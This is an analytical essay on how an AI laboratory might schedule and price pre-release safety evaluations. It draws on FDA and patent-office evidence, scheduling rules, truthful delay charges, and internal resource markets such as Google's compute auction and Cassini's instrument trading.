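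In a follow-up covering a longer period, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that approvals piled up just before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. They suspect that deadlines harm the last stages of a review, when the agency settles a drug's label and how to manage its risks. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, answered that this data set also contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. When they cleaned the data and allowed for those explanations, the relationship was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli was an FDA economist and had taken part in the agency's reply in 2008, so he was not a neutral critic, but the objection is serious. A difficult drug may keep reviewers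 busy until the deadline and also be more dangerous, in which case the deadline did not cause the safety problems.

None of these comparisons measures how many hours reviewers spent. A drug approved in the tenth month was under review for longer than one approved in the seventh, and the fees that came with the deadlines also paid for more staff. At most, the evidence shows that rushing the end of a review does harm, and the two sides still disagree about that.

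The evidence on patents is better. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) studies examiners at the US Patent Office, who get less time per application with each promotion. According to tables in Frakes and Wasserman's 2014 working paper, the office allows 45.1 hours at pay grade GS-7 and 23.4 hours at GS-14 for an application in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields. In compound tools, one of the simplest, the allowance falls from 19.7 hours to 10.2.

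Frakes and Wasserman followed the same examiners through their promotions, using 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 and decided by July 2012. This rules out the possibility that senior examiners are simply more generous. Supervisors also generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so promotion doesn't bring an examiner better inventions. After allowing for years of experience, they estimated that roughly halving an examiner's time raised the share of applications granted by 9 to 19 percentage points. If every examiner had as many hours as a GS-7, the office's grant rate would fall by about 14 points. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) reports a similar result from their later work, with a grant rate 29% higher at GS-14 than at GS-7.

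More grants indicate worse decisions only if the additional patents were undeserved. Frakes and Wasserman assume that an examiner with enough time is right on average, and they didn't re-examine the inventions. But they found that examiners with less time searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer obviousness rejections, which take especially long to justify. Owners also tended to renew the resulting patents less often, and later patents cited them less. Promotion to the highest grades reduces supervision as well as time, and the reduced supervision could explain some of the rise in grants, although promotions at lower grades reduce time without changing supervision.

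### From patents and drugs to AI models

Patent examiners who run out of time grant more applications, because the office has to grant an application unless the examiner can give a reason to refuse it. An AI laboratory might have the same default in practice if it sets a launch date and goes ahead unless evaluators object. Cutting testers' hours would then lead to more releases of dangerous models. If evaluators instead have to show that a model is below a danger threshold before release, a shortage of hours should lead to more delays or stricter safeguards. A laboratory that wants to know how a shortage affects its decisions should check which of these defaults it follows.

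The size of the patent effect doesn't apply to AI testing. A patent examiner spends 19 hours on an average application, mostly reading and writing alone, and the office handles hundreds of thousands of applications a year. A laboratory tests a few very different models, using teams of people and extensive automation. Halving the testers' time might have little effect if automated tests find most of the faults, or a large one if the cut removes hours from the only virologist. In the 400-hour example, halving the total raises the remaining harm from 8.1 units to 22, but the patent data don't support that figure for AI.

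Some mistakes are also harder to undo than others. A court can cancel a bad patent, and the FDA can withdraw a drug, though too late for patients already harmed. A laboratory can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall a stolen copy or instructions an attacker has already received. A few missed faults could therefore cause nearly all the harm, and an average error rate like the one for patents would give little information about them.

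After releasing several models, a laboratory could collect better evidence by picking one at random, testing it for another 100 hours, and recording any serious fault that the release test missed. Random choice matters because managers would otherwise pick the models that already worried them. Results would build up slowly, but they would come from the laboratory's own models and testers, and engineers would have a chance to fix any fault before someone outside found it.

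## Who is tested first, and how to get honest claims of urgency

Once evaluators have decided how much testing each model needs, they need a priority rule to determine which waiting model to test next. Most such rules depend on how much each team loses by waiting. Evaluators get that figure largely from the team itself, which has reason to exaggerate it.

### Four ways to order the queue

The three invented teams can be tested in six orders. Team A needs four weeks of testing and loses $40 million a week, B needs one week and loses $15 million a week, and C needs two weeks and loses $24 million a week.

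| Order of testing | A's delay cost | B's delay cost | C's delay cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, A | $280 million | $15 million | $72 million | $367 million |
| C, B, A | $280 million | $45 million | $48 million | $373 million |
| B, A, C | $200 million | $15 million | $168 million | $383 million |
| C, A, B | $240 million | $105 million | $48 million | $393 million |
| A, B, C | $160 million | $75 million | $168 million | $403 million |
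| A, C, B | $160 million | $105 million | $144 million | $409 million |

Under first come, first served, evaluators test models in the order they become ready. If that order is random, the total averages $388 million, which is $21 million more than the cheapest order. This is a fairly small price for a rule that is easy to check and gives teams no reason to exaggerate their urgency. Teams can still abuse it by joining the queue with an unfinished checkpoint. *Optimal Queue Design* (Che and Tercieux, 2023) shows that, under a mild condition, first come, first served is the best rule when the designer also has to give people a reason to join the queue and stay in it. That advantage matters less in a laboratory, where a team can't release its model without going through the evaluators.

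A rule that W. E. Smith published in 1956 gives the order with the lowest total delay cost. The evaluators divide each team's weekly delay cost by the weeks of testing its model needs, then test the models in order from the highest result to the lowest. B scores 15, C scores 12 and A scores 10, so the order is B, C, A. The frontier model goes last, even though its team loses the most each week, because testing it first would hold up the others for a month.

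To see why the rule works, start with A, B, C and swap neighbours. While A is in front, B waits four weeks for it and loses $60 million. If they swap, A waits one week for B and loses $40 million, so the swap saves $20 million and makes no difference to C. Swapping A and C then saves another $16 million, because C loses $96 million behind A while A loses only $80 million behind C. No further swap saves anything, and the total has fallen from $403 million to $367 million. In general, if w is a team's weekly delay cost and p is the length of its test, model 1 should go before model 2 when

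w₁p₂ > w₂p₁, or equivalently w₁/p₁ > w₂/p₂

The rule is standard in scheduling theory, and *Elements of Scheduling* (2020) devotes a chapter to it. It also works when there is some uncertainty about how long tests will take. A Georgia Tech project report, *Turnpike Heuristics for Stochastic Scheduling and Control of Queueing Networks*, found that using each job's expected length gives nearly the best order, even when several machines work in parallel. *Minimization of Time-Varying Costs in Single-Machine Scheduling* extends the rule to some costs that change over time, which would help a team whose delay becomes more expensive as a competitor's launch approaches.

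A laboratory could instead test models in order of launch date, earliest first. This minimises the longest delay past any team's launch date, a result the teaching page *Single Machine Scheduling* credits to Jackson in 1955. If A has promised to launch at the end of week 5, C at the end of week 6 and B at the end of week 7, the evaluators test A, then C, then B. That is the most expensive order in the table, but all three teams launch on time, whereas A would be two weeks late under Smith's order.

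Which of these two rules is better depends on when a team starts to lose money. The table assumes that a team loses money every week before release, as it would if customers were ready to buy its model today. If teams lose nothing until their promised dates have passed, the order A, C, B costs nothing and Smith's order costs $80 million. *An Economic Evaluation of Job Shop Dispatching Rules* describes a similar trade-off in factories, where doing the shortest jobs first makes fuller use of the equipment, while doing the jobs with the least time to spare first meets more promised dates. Teams can also easily manipulate launch dates by announcing early ones.

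An executive who chooses the order case by case can consider factors that no ratio includes, such as a rival's plans or a model's importance to later research, but teams will lobby them. *Asymmetric Information, Incentives and Intrafirm Resource Allocation* points out that if division managers didn't care who received a resource, headquarters could find out where it would be most productive just by asking them. Model teams do care, so an executive who asks them is likely to hear that every launch is urgent.

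### When a checkpoint is late

If A has the first slot and its checkpoint arrives two weeks late, the evaluators can hold the slot or test another team's model. If they hold it, A finishes after six weeks, B after seven and C after nine, and the total is $561 million. If A forfeits the slot and the evaluators test B and C first, the total is $367 million. A's checkpoint arrives during C's test, so the evaluators are never idle.

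Forfeiture also gives A a stronger reason to be on time. With a held slot, being late costs A $80 million, which is too little to make it spend $100 million on extra computing power. With forfeiture, being late would make A finish three weeks behind plan and lose $120 million, so it would buy the computing power. In this example the purchase would be a mistake for the company, which would pay $100 million to keep an order that costs $403 million, when letting A be late would have given it the $367 million order. Forfeiture gives teams good incentives only if the original order was a good one.

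A laboratory that treats slots as the teams' property may find it hard to change the order later. If A moved from first to last, B and C would gain $156 million and A would lose only $120 million, so a deal could leave all three better off. But each team has reason to misstate what the change is worth to it. Gershkov and Schweinzer, in *When queueing is better than push and shove*, show that voluntary trades without outside money cannot efficiently reorder a queue in which everyone has a fixed place, as under first come, first served. It would be simpler for the laboratory to say from the start that a slot depends on having a checkpoint ready.

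### Research models at the back of the queue

Suppose a fourth team, D, has a research model that needs two weeks of testing and loses $4 million for each week of delay. Its ratio is 2, so under Smith's rule it goes last. If the laboratory keeps producing commercial models, each new one can overtake D, and D may wait indefinitely.

We can roughly estimate how long D might wait by assuming random arrivals, as in the earlier queue formula. In an example where tests average two weeks, commercial models take up 70% of the evaluators' time and research models take up 10%. If evaluators test models in order of arrival, both kinds wait eight weeks on average. If commercial models always go first, they wait a little over five weeks on average, and research models wait nearly 27. If commercial models took up all the testing time, evaluators would never get to the research models.

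One remedy is to let a model's weight grow while it waits. If D's weekly figure rises by $2 million for each week in the queue, its ratio matches C's after ten weeks. *Price and Service Discrimination in Queuing Systems* analyses a rule of this general kind, in which priorities change with the state of the queue. A laboratory could also set a maximum wait.

D may be last only because the weights leave out most of its value. If its model helps defenders find software flaws, and each week of use is worth $30 million to the public, counting that benefit raises D's ratio from 2 to 17 and puts it first. Testing D first would cost the other three teams $158 million in delay, but it would bring D's release forward by seven weeks, which is worth $238 million to the company and the public together. Counting public benefit can also lower a model's place. In the earlier example of customers who switch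 to competitors, a week's delay to A costs the public only $10 million, which would give A a ratio of 2.5.

A dangerous model on a secure server harms nobody while it waits, so its danger justifies a deeper test but not an earlier one. But if employees already use the model, every week without a test leaves its faults undiscovered. If testing A would prevent an expected $30 million of harm per week of internal use, A's weight rises to $70 million and its ratio to 17.5, which puts it ahead of B. Once the public can use a model, its remaining expected harm counts against the benefits of release. If the harm exceeds those benefits, the laboratory should not release the model, whatever its place in the queue.

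Someone outside the model teams has to estimate these benefits and harms, because a team has no special knowledge of them and has a stake in the estimate.

### Quotas and priorities for computing power

Software can already apply some of these rules to automated tests. Red Hat's *Manage LLM evaluation workloads at scale with EvalHub and Kueue* (2026) explains how to combine EvalHub, which runs benchmark tests on language models, with Kueue, which controls when each test can start on a shared group of computers.

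An administrator gives each team a quota. In Red Hat's example, two teams each get 32 processor cores, 128 gibibytes of memory and four GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Teams can borrow quota that others aren't using. According to Kueue's *Cluster Queue* documentation page, a team with jobs waiting can start them within its own quota before a borrower starts anything new.

Kueue sorts waiting jobs by priority and then by arrival. Red Hat suggests a priority of 1,000 for checking production models, 500 for routine evaluations and 100 for experiments. EvalHub gives every job a priority of 0 by default, so jobs run in order of arrival. An administrator can allow urgent jobs to interrupt less urgent ones, but an interrupted evaluation has to start again from the beginning. Red Hat therefore recommends a separate queue for evaluations in which no job can interrupt another.

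Users whose jobs are stuck behind higher-priority ones can wait, or they can raise their own job's priority, as Red Hat advises. It gives similar advice to users whose jobs were interrupted. Raising the priority works for one user, but if everyone does it, all the jobs end up with a priority of 1,000 and Kueue is back to first come, first served.

Jobs in Kueue can also forfeit their slots. Some jobs can run only when all their parts are running, and Kueue's *All-or-nothing Scheduling* explains that a job with missing parts could otherwise hold computers indefinitely. Under the settings in Kueue's *Setup All-or-nothing with ready Pods*, a job that isn't fully running within a time limit, normally 30 minutes, loses its computers and rejoins the queue. The administrator chooses whether it returns to its original place or takes a new one based on when it lost its slot. After each further failure,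 the job waits about twice as long before it can try again, up to an hour. A laboratory could treat late checkpoints similarly, perhaps letting a team keep its original place the first time and sending it to the back if it is late again.

Kueue rations processors, memory and GPUs, but not the experts who have to read the results.

### Charging teams for the delay they cause

Smith's rule has the same weakness as Kueue's priorities, because teams can exaggerate their urgency without penalty. If A claims to lose $80 million a week, its ratio rises to 20 and it goes first. A finishes three weeks earlier and saves $120 million, while B and C lose $156 million. The company is $36 million worse off, even though the evaluators followed the rule.

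The laboratory can prevent this by charging each team the cost of the delay it causes other teams. Dolan (1978), in *Incentive Mechanisms for Priority Queuing Problems*, proved that under such a charge a user does best by revealing its true delay cost. Economists call this a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) charge. Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, studied how a company could pay the managers of its semi-independent units to give head office accurate information.

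A team's charge is the other teams' total delay cost with that team in the queue, minus their total delay cost without it. If all three teams are honest, the order is B, C, A and the charges are as follows.

| Team | Who waits for it | Charge | Its own delay cost | Total cost to the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | C and A, for one week | $64 million | $15 million | $79 million |
| C | A, for two weeks | $80 million | $72 million | $152 million |
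| A | Nobody | $0 | $280 million | $280 million |

A no longer gains by lying. Going first would still save it $120 million, but it would have to pay $156 million for delaying B and C by four weeks each. It would lose $36 million, exactly what the lie costs the company. A would also lose money with a smaller lie. If it claimed $50 million a week, it would overtake only C, saving $80 million and paying $96 million.

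Understating urgency to reduce the bill doesn't work either. If B claimed to lose only $11 million a week, it would fall behind C and pay $24 million less, but it would finish two weeks later and lose $30 million.

These results don't depend on the particular numbers. A team's total cost is:

its own delay cost + the others' delay cost with it in the queue − the others' delay cost without it

The first two terms add up to the whole company's delay cost, and the last term does not depend on the team's claim. A team can therefore reduce its own total only by reducing the company's total, which Smith's rule minimizes when the team reports its true urgency. Honesty is the team's best choice even if others lie, because an honest claim still produces the lowest total given what the others have claimed. This makes the charge a truthful rule, meaning that no team gains by misstating its urgency.

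### Charges when models keep arriving

In the example, all the teams are present when the evaluators calculate the charges, but a laboratory with a steady stream of models also has to consider teams that haven't arrived yet. Naor (1969), in *The Regulation of Queue Size by Levying Tolls*, showed that customers acting in their own interest usually make a queue too long, because they ignore the delay they cause for later arrivals.

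Naor's model has one queue, random arrivals, and customers who see how many others are present before deciding whether to join. In an invented example, each release is worth $60 million to its team, and each week in the queue or under test costs the team $6 million. Tests average two weeks, and 0.4 models arrive per week. A team that finds four models ahead of it expects to take ten weeks and break even, so teams will join until five models are present. Naor's formula shows that the teams' combined net gain is highest with a limit of two models, including the one under test. That limit turns away about a quarter of the models but raises the combined net gain from about $10.7 million a week to $12.6 million.

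A toll of $30 million has the same effect, because a team still gains by joining with one model ahead of it but not with two. The toll should not become a source of income for the evaluators. Naor found that a toll collector who maximizes revenue sets the price too high. In this example the collector would charge $48 million, and teams would join only when the evaluators were free.

Naor's tolls make sense only if the laboratory can turn some teams away. It can tell a team with an experimental product to wait, or a team with a small update to combine it with its next release. But a team that declines to pay must not be allowed to release its model untested, or the toll would encourage the releases that evaluators most need to prevent.

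Naor assumes that all customers lose the same amount by waiting. Mendelson and Whang (1990), in *Optimal Incentive-Compatible Priority Pricing for the M/M/1 Queue*, allow several classes of user with different delay costs, service times and levels of demand. They derive prices that maximize total net value when users decide for themselves whether to join and at what priority. A laboratory could offer teams a menu of such prices, charging more for priorities that push more teams back. It would have to estimate how many models of each kind were coming, which is difficult with only a few releases a year.

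*Congestion and Network Externalities in the Short Run Pricing* observes that companies tend to charge for internal services at either a share of past costs or the price of an outside alternative, and that both methods ignore the effect on other users. A bill for four weeks of evaluators' salaries would be far less than the $156 million that A costs B and C by going first.

The charges will probably not cover the full cost of the evaluation group. Dewan and Mendelson (1990), in *User Delay Costs and Internal Pricing for a Service Facility*, found that a company which chooses both the price and the size of a shared facility to maximise net value should expect the facility to run at a loss. For example, if teams pay the full cost of the capacity they use and evaluators are busy 80% of the time, the charges cover 80% of the evaluators' cost but not the spare time that keeps the queue short.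 To break even, a laboratory would have to overcharge its teams or eliminate the spare time.

### Would the charges work inside a company?

The theory assumes that a team minds paying, but managers spend their employer's money, so a manager might willingly spend $156 million to launch three weeks earlier. Groves and Loeb (1979), in *Incentives in a Divisionalized Firm*, proposed including the charge in the score headquarters uses to judge a manager. If a division's report changes a central decision, headquarters subtracts the reported effect on other divisions' profits from that manager's score. No money has to change hands. A's manager would save $120 million by exaggerating, but the $156 million charge would leave the manager's score $36 million lower than before.

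This depends on managers caring mainly about the score. Groves and Loeb also assume that managers know their own business perfectly and don't shirk. *The Groves Scheme, Profit Sharing and Moral Hazard* considers managers who dislike effort and finds that a reinterpreted version of the scheme still works in a case without uncertainty. Simply giving managers a share of total profit generally doesn't work once effort matters. *Delay Cost and Incentive Schemes for Multiple Users* finds that headquarters may have to charge more than the expected delay cost to stop a "greedy" division manager. In an AI laboratory, a manager could care more about the prestige of launching before a rival than about any internal score.

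Teams may also collude, and VCG charges protect only against a team that lies on its own. If every team is honest, A is last and pays nothing. If A claimed to lose only $1 million a week, it would still be last, but B's charge would fall from $64 million to $25 million and C's from $80 million to $2 million. B and C could return the favour later. The false claim does no harm until D joins the queue. It would then put D ahead of A, saving D $16 million but costing A $80 million. Executives can discourage such deals by comparing claims with sales forecasts and later revenue, although they would struggle to tell a favour from a bad forecast.

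Another complaint is that the charges leave a surplus, $144 million in the example. Within one company this isn't a real loss, because the money stays in its accounts, but teams may still resent it. The laboratory can return the surplus as long as no team can influence its own rebate. With three teams, each can receive the charge that arises between the other two. A gets the $24 million that B pays for delaying C, B gets the $80 million that C pays for delaying A, and C gets the $40 million that B pays for delaying A. The rebates total $144 million, and every team still does best by telling the truth. Mitra (2001) notes in *Mechanism Design in Queueing Problems* that few kinds of decision allow truthfulness, efficiency and a balanced budget all at once, but that queues whose delay costs rise in proportion to the wait are among them. However, rebates would make collusion more attractive, since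 teams could raise one another's rebates.

People may also object that rich teams would crowd out poor ones. D, with its $4 million a week, could never afford to go before A, but Smith's rule would put D last even without charges. That order is right unless D's figure leaves out a public benefit, in which case the laboratory should add the benefit to D's weight and cover the corresponding part of its charge. The objection is stronger when budgets reflect past success or an executive's favour, because a rich team may then outbid a poor one that has a better reason to go first. A laboratory could give teams equal allowances of credits instead of money, which organisations that share other scarce facilities have tried.

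### Inflated requests for testers' hours

Some evaluation capacity, such as computing power or testers' hours, is easier to divide than to queue for. Dividing it in proportion to what teams request gives them a reason to exaggerate. If 100 hours are available and A asks for 80 while C asks for 40, A gets 67 and C gets 33. C can get the 40 hours it needs by asking for 53, which gives A a reason to ask for more as well.

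In *Capacity Choice and Allocation*, Cachon and Lariviere (1999) studied this problem for a supplier that can't fill all its retailers' orders, and found that many sharing rules encourage retailers to order more than they need. In *An Equilibrium Analysis of Linear, Proportional and Uniform Allocation of Scarce Capacity*, Lariviere and Cachon (1999) showed that proportional sharing may have no stable outcome, in which case a retailer can justify any inflated order. Linear sharing, which cuts every order by the same amount, has the same weakness.

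Uniform sharing gives teams no reason to inflate their requests. Each team starts with an equal share, any team that wants less gets only what it asked for, and the rest goes to those that want more. C gets its 40 hours and A gets 60. A would still get 60 if it asked for 200, and if C asked for more, it would gain only hours it had no use for. Equal quotas with borrowing, as in Red Hat's example, work similarly.

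Spiliotopoulou, Donohue and Gürbüz (2022), in *Ordering behavior and the impact of allocation mechanisms*, tested the three rules in laboratory experiments in which people played retailers. Participants ordered what they really needed 45% of the time under uniform sharing and less than 10% of the time under the other two rules, according to Gürbüz's summary of the research. The misstatements were also smaller under uniform sharing. Because people often misstated their needs even when honesty was the best strategy, a laboratory should expect some false claims under VCG charges too, especially while teams are still learning how the charges work.

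Uniform sharing also doesn't account for which team would make the best use of an extra hour. Cachon and Lariviere proved that no truthful sharing rule in their setting maximises the retailers' total profit, and that switching to a truthful rule can leave everyone worse off. VCG charges can achieve both honesty and the lowest total cost because they use payments as well as the division of capacity. Spiliotopoulou and colleagues propose a "tailored uniform" rule that provides some of this flexibility without payments. It allows larger differences between retailers' shares, still gives nobody a reason to misstate an order, and did better than plain uniform sharing when retailers' needs differed.

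If testers' hours are allocated by past use, a model team might use hours it doesn't need, just to protect next year's allocation. Cachon and Lariviere's *Capacity Allocation Using Past Sales* analyses a similar rule, "turn-and-earn", which is common in the car industry. A dealer's past sales determine its share of scarce cars, so dealers can influence their future shares by what they sell now.

All these rules assume that people want more of whatever they are sharing, but model teams often don't want more testing for dangerous capabilities. If a team asked for five hours of such testing, uniform sharing would give it exactly five.

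### Payment may buy an earlier slot, never less depth

Delay charges give teams more reason to avoid testing. C could already save $24 million by passing off its model as a minor update that needs a week less testing. With the charges, it would save another $40 million if it kept its place in the queue, because A would wait a week less. To deter C with random full evaluations and a penalty worth four weeks of delay, the laboratory would have to run them in two cases out of five instead of one in five.

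A laboratory can therefore use the charges safely only if teams can pay for an earlier slot but not for a shorter test or a lower evaluation tier. The evaluators should set the depth of each test before the teams state their urgency. This also gives teams fewer ways to manipulate the order. *Priority Auctions and Queue Disciplines that Depend on Processing Time* (Kittsteiner and Moldovanu, 2004) studies queues in which only the customers know how long their jobs will take, but when evaluators decide the length of a test, teams cannot misstate it.

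Overruns need special treatment. If a worrying result on day four adds a week to A's test and the laboratory charges A for that week, A's engineers would have a financial reason not to help the evaluators look further. The laboratory could instead charge for the planned length and pay for extra investigation itself. A would still pay for time it wasted, for example by delivering its checkpoint late.

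A team that is outbid for an early slot may have too little time for testing before its launch. If it needs four weeks of testing and its slot starts two weeks before the promised launch date, the launch has to be delayed. Otherwise the team gets a less thorough test because it was outbid, even though the bids were only for earlier slots.

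## Internal auctions, credits and trading: what happened where they were tried

*Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2009) describes an internal market at Google in which teams bid for computing resources and all winners pay the same price per unit. Google's engineers chose this ordinary auction over truthful, VCG-style delay charges. Such charges are generally too hard to compute when many teams bid for combinations of resources, and they can leave two winners paying different prices for the same thing.

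A company can auction evaluation slots to teams that bid from their real budgets, give each team an allowance of credits that buy only slots and can't be turned into cash, or assign slots first and let teams trade them. Most of the organisations that tried these methods combined two of them.

An auction for places in the evaluators' queue can easily put teams in the wrong order. Suppose each of the three invented teams treats a credit as worth $1 million of delay and bids for first place by comparing it with last place. A and C would each pay up to 120 credits, and B only 90. B would drop out of the bidding before the others, although the cheapest order starts with B. This happens because a flat price doesn't depend on how long the winner will keep the evaluators. If the laboratory instead charges by the week of testing, B will pay up to 90 credits a week, C up to 60 and A up to 30, which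 produces the cheapest order: B, C, A.

### Bidding for computers

Sutherland (1968), in *A futures market in computer time*, described an internal auction at Harvard in which users of a shared computer bid for future hours in a currency called yen. More important projects got more yen. Users got their yen back once their booked time was over, so nobody hoarded it or rushed to spend it at the end of the month. Sutherland described a working practice, not an experiment, so his account can't show how much the auction improved the use of the computer's time.

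Google's market was much larger, with about 100 bidders, mostly engineering teams, and about 100 pools of resources. Each pool was one resource, such as memory, in one cluster of computers. Google had previously charged a fixed price. Under the market, it gave teams "budget dollars" to buy long-term quotas from the company or from one another. Because processors are useless without memory nearby, a team could bid for a bundle of resources and would get either the whole bundle or nothing. It could also list equivalent bundles in other clusters as alternatives.

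The company set each starting price by multiplying the resource's real cost by a factor that rose with how full the cluster was. A program added up what teams wanted at those prices. Wherever demand exceeded supply, it raised the price a little and added up demand again. It switched each bid to the cheapest bundle on the bid's list and dropped the bid if that bundle cost more than the team's limit. The program stopped when demand no longer exceeded supply in any pool, which took a few minutes.

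Google ran six of these auctions over several months. Most bids were for underused clusters and most offers to sell came from crowded ones, as the company had hoped. Some large teams sold their places in crowded clusters at high prices and moved. Others paid a premium to stay, because rebuilding their software for another cluster would have taken engineers' time. A central manager would have struggled to tell which teams could move with little engineering work.

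Teams also learned what things cost. The median gap between a winning bid and the final price fell from 0.9% to 0.25% and then 0.09% over three auctions. But the share of trades that went through showed no clear trend, at 59%, 88% and 50%. Stokely and colleagues report a significant improvement in the use of Google's computers but give no overall figure or comparison group.

Some teams found they could profit from price differences between successive auctions. Google responded with a stricter budgeting process to discourage hoarding and inflated estimates. The paper covers only the pilot, so it doesn't show whether the auctions lasted.

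Users behaved more strategically on Mirage, an auction system for a shared testbed of 148 wireless sensors, where they bid for groups of sensors at particular times. *Addressing Strategic Behavior in a Deployed Microeconomic Resource Allocator*, by Ng, Buonadonna and colleagues, covers four months in which 11 research projects received 312,148 sensor-hours, roughly 70% of the testbed's capacity. Users bid low when they saw little competition, for example. This saved currency but hid how much they needed the sensors, which the auction was meant to reveal.

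Another problem was that some users could not or would not plan their work around an auction they might lose. *Practical Market-Based Resource Allocation*, by AuYoung, Chun and colleagues, draws on Mirage and on a second auction system, which served PlanetLab, a worldwide network of research computers. The researchers designed a "buy-it-now" option that let cautious users get resources at once for a higher price. They also proposed a tax on saved currency, since a user who saves for long enough can eventually outbid everyone.

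The PlanetLab auction ran for six months, and Mirage for longer. Bidding takes effort, and users used to first come, first served may get only a slightly better allocation in return. Shneidman, Ng and colleagues, who were optimistic about markets themselves, observed in *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems* that such projects reappear every few years but have not caught on.

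### How Cassini's instrument teams traded kilograms for dollars

The best results come from a market with far fewer participants: the teams building scientific instruments for NASA's Cassini spacecraft, which launched to Saturn in 1997. They competed for money, mass, electrical power and capacity to send data.

On most spacecraft a manager holds back a reserve of these resources for teams that run into trouble. Robin Hanson (1999), an economist who ran Cassini's market as a doctoral student, wrote in a mailing-list message that the reserve usually goes at the last minute to whichever team seems most desperate. Matson (2011), who was the mission's project scientist, adds in *Cassini Free Market Resource Allocation* that teams learn to declare trouble early and hide any surplus.

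Cassini's managers instead gave the whole reserve, about 15%, to the instrument teams at the start. They also promised to fly any instrument delivered on time and within its limits. If a team later needed more of something, it had to trade for it. Everyone could see the offers and trades electronically. Three senior managers could veto a trade, but nobody could appeal once it had gone through.

Trades could involve three or four teams. One team might give mass to a second, which gave money to a third, which gave power to the first. A broker and a computer program helped find these combinations. A team with money it didn't need that year could lend it at interest. A team with spare mass had good reason to trade it, since it would be worthless to them after launch.

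The market ended when the teams had built their instruments. *Bidding Your Way to the Launch Pad* (Wessen and Porter, 2013) reports that the instruments' total cost ended up within 1% of the initial estimates and that their total mass fell by 7%. *Optimization of Space System Development Resources* (2011) puts the cost growth at 0.9% and reports that all eleven instruments were finished on time. Wessen and Porter count twelve instrument teams, and Matson counts 18 instruments, probably because he includes those on the Huygens probe.

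These figures are impressive, but they don't isolate the effect of trading. Before the market opened, managers negotiated a contract with each team and asked experts to check that it was achievable. The promise of a flight gave teams another reason to stay within their limits. No similar spacecraft went through the same preparations without a market, and most accounts of Cassini come from people who helped run the exchange or who advocate such markets. Still, NASA used a similar system for its Terra satellite, and those instruments also arrived on time, with almost no growth in cost or mass.

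Other parts of NASA were more cautious. In 1991 researchers designed a market for time on the Deep Space Network, the antennas that communicate with distant spacecraft. It was never approved beyond the experimental phase, according to Wessen's 2002 doctoral thesis, *Market-Based Systems for Solving Space Exploration Resource Allocation Problems*. Wessen and Porter recall that people could see how the market might work but thought the consequences of failure would be too great. A laboratory's managers might reasonably feel the same about using an auction to schedule tests of a dangerous model.

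### Credits that buy only one thing

Wessen also applied markets to the small experiments that flew in lockers on the Space Shuttle's middeck. NASA's internal organisations competed for lockers, power and astronauts' time, and a committee ranked their payloads. Under the proposed scheme, each organisation would get a budget of tokens to bid for higher priority. A computer program would then fill the flight by priority class, choosing the combination of payloads with the most tokens bid on it.

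In controlled experiments, this market generally used the Shuttle's resources more efficiently than the ranking did. Participants had a reason to adjust their requests, perhaps by asking for less power or fewer lockers. Most did better than under NASA's system, often by a large margin, and the few who did worse lost relatively little. But the participants were people playing the role of NASA organisations. When Wessen and Porter later listed the space projects that had used such a market successfully, they named Cassini and Terra but not the Shuttle.

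An auction can also shift resources towards a few participants. IGERT's *Allocation mechanisms within collaboratories* describes University of Michigan experiments on access to shared research facilities. Two kinds of auction, one of them a VCG auction, were more efficient than a system in which participants submitted rankings. The ranking system shared the resources more equally, which matters if some participants have small budgets because nobody has yet noticed that their work is important.

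Feeding America, a network of American food banks, combines bidding with a fair starting point. *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast 2017), by an economist who helped design the system, describes how it works. Until 2005, the network's head office offered each donated truckload to the food bank whose turn had come, without knowing what that food bank already had, so it might offer potatoes to one with plenty. The network then began to give food banks credits, called shares, with more going to those that served more poor people. Food banks spend their shares in daily auctions, and the network returns the spent shares to them by the same formula.

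The head office soon learned from the prices that food banks would bid far more shares per pound for cereal and pasta than for fresh produce, which many could get locally. A food bank with good local donors could save its shares for the few loads it really wanted. Food banks too small to follow the auctions closely could ask the network to bid for them.

The system was still running when Prendergast wrote, more than a decade later. Food arrived every day and there were plenty of bidders. A food bank that lost one auction could usually bid on something similar within days. The food banks are also separate charities, so the head office couldn't order them to reveal their stocks, whereas a company has more power over its own teams.

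### What changes when the resource is an evaluation

The published system cards and safety frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI describe no auctions, credit allowances or trading of evaluation slots, though a laboratory could run such a system privately. Google's 2009 market shows that a large technology company can allocate computing power this way, but computing power is the easiest part of evaluation capacity to sell.

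Google had about 100 bidders, while an AI laboratory may have three to seven teams approaching release at once. With so few bidders, one team's bid can set the price, and everyone can guess who made it. Trading needs fewer participants than an auction, and it worked among Cassini's dozen or so teams. But those teams had several resources to exchange over five years, so a team with nothing to offer in one trade could have something to offer in the next. Feeding America's auctions run daily, which makes them a poor model for a laboratory with a release every six weeks.

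Testing time is also harder to define than the things these markets sold, because a test can overrun, while a kilogram of mass stays the same after a trade. Matson's main lesson from Cassini was that managers must define the commodities and rules clearly, because uncertainty "kills" the system. A laboratory can promise a team second place in the queue but not a start on 14 March. Mirage's buy-it-now option would not help much if a team needs a firm date, because buying a slot does not stop the test ahead of it from overrunning.

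Cassini's managers could give teams the whole reserve because an instrument that ran short would mainly harm its own builders, who might lose their place on the mission. If a laboratory gave away all its testers' spare weeks, it would have none left to investigate a worrying test result, and the team being tested might be glad not to buy more testing time.

Each type of expert's time needs a separate market. If team C needs both biologists and cyber testers but wins only the biologists, it has paid for a slot that doesn't bring its release any closer. Google's all-or-nothing bundles solve this problem, and with three teams a person could work out the combinations by hand. A laboratory with only one suitable virologist has a harder problem, because a higher price won't produce a second one in time, although it might lead managers to hire one for next year.

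Secrecy also makes trading harder. On Cassini, every team could see the others' reserves, and Matson thought this helped because teams could suggest trades or give away what they could spare. AI model teams may keep unreleased models secret even from colleagues, partly to reduce leaks. If someone offers 90 credits for a slot in March, the other teams learn that an important model is nearly ready. A broker could collect sealed offers and reveal only the trades that suit both sides. With three teams, though, the losers could probably work out who had outbid them.

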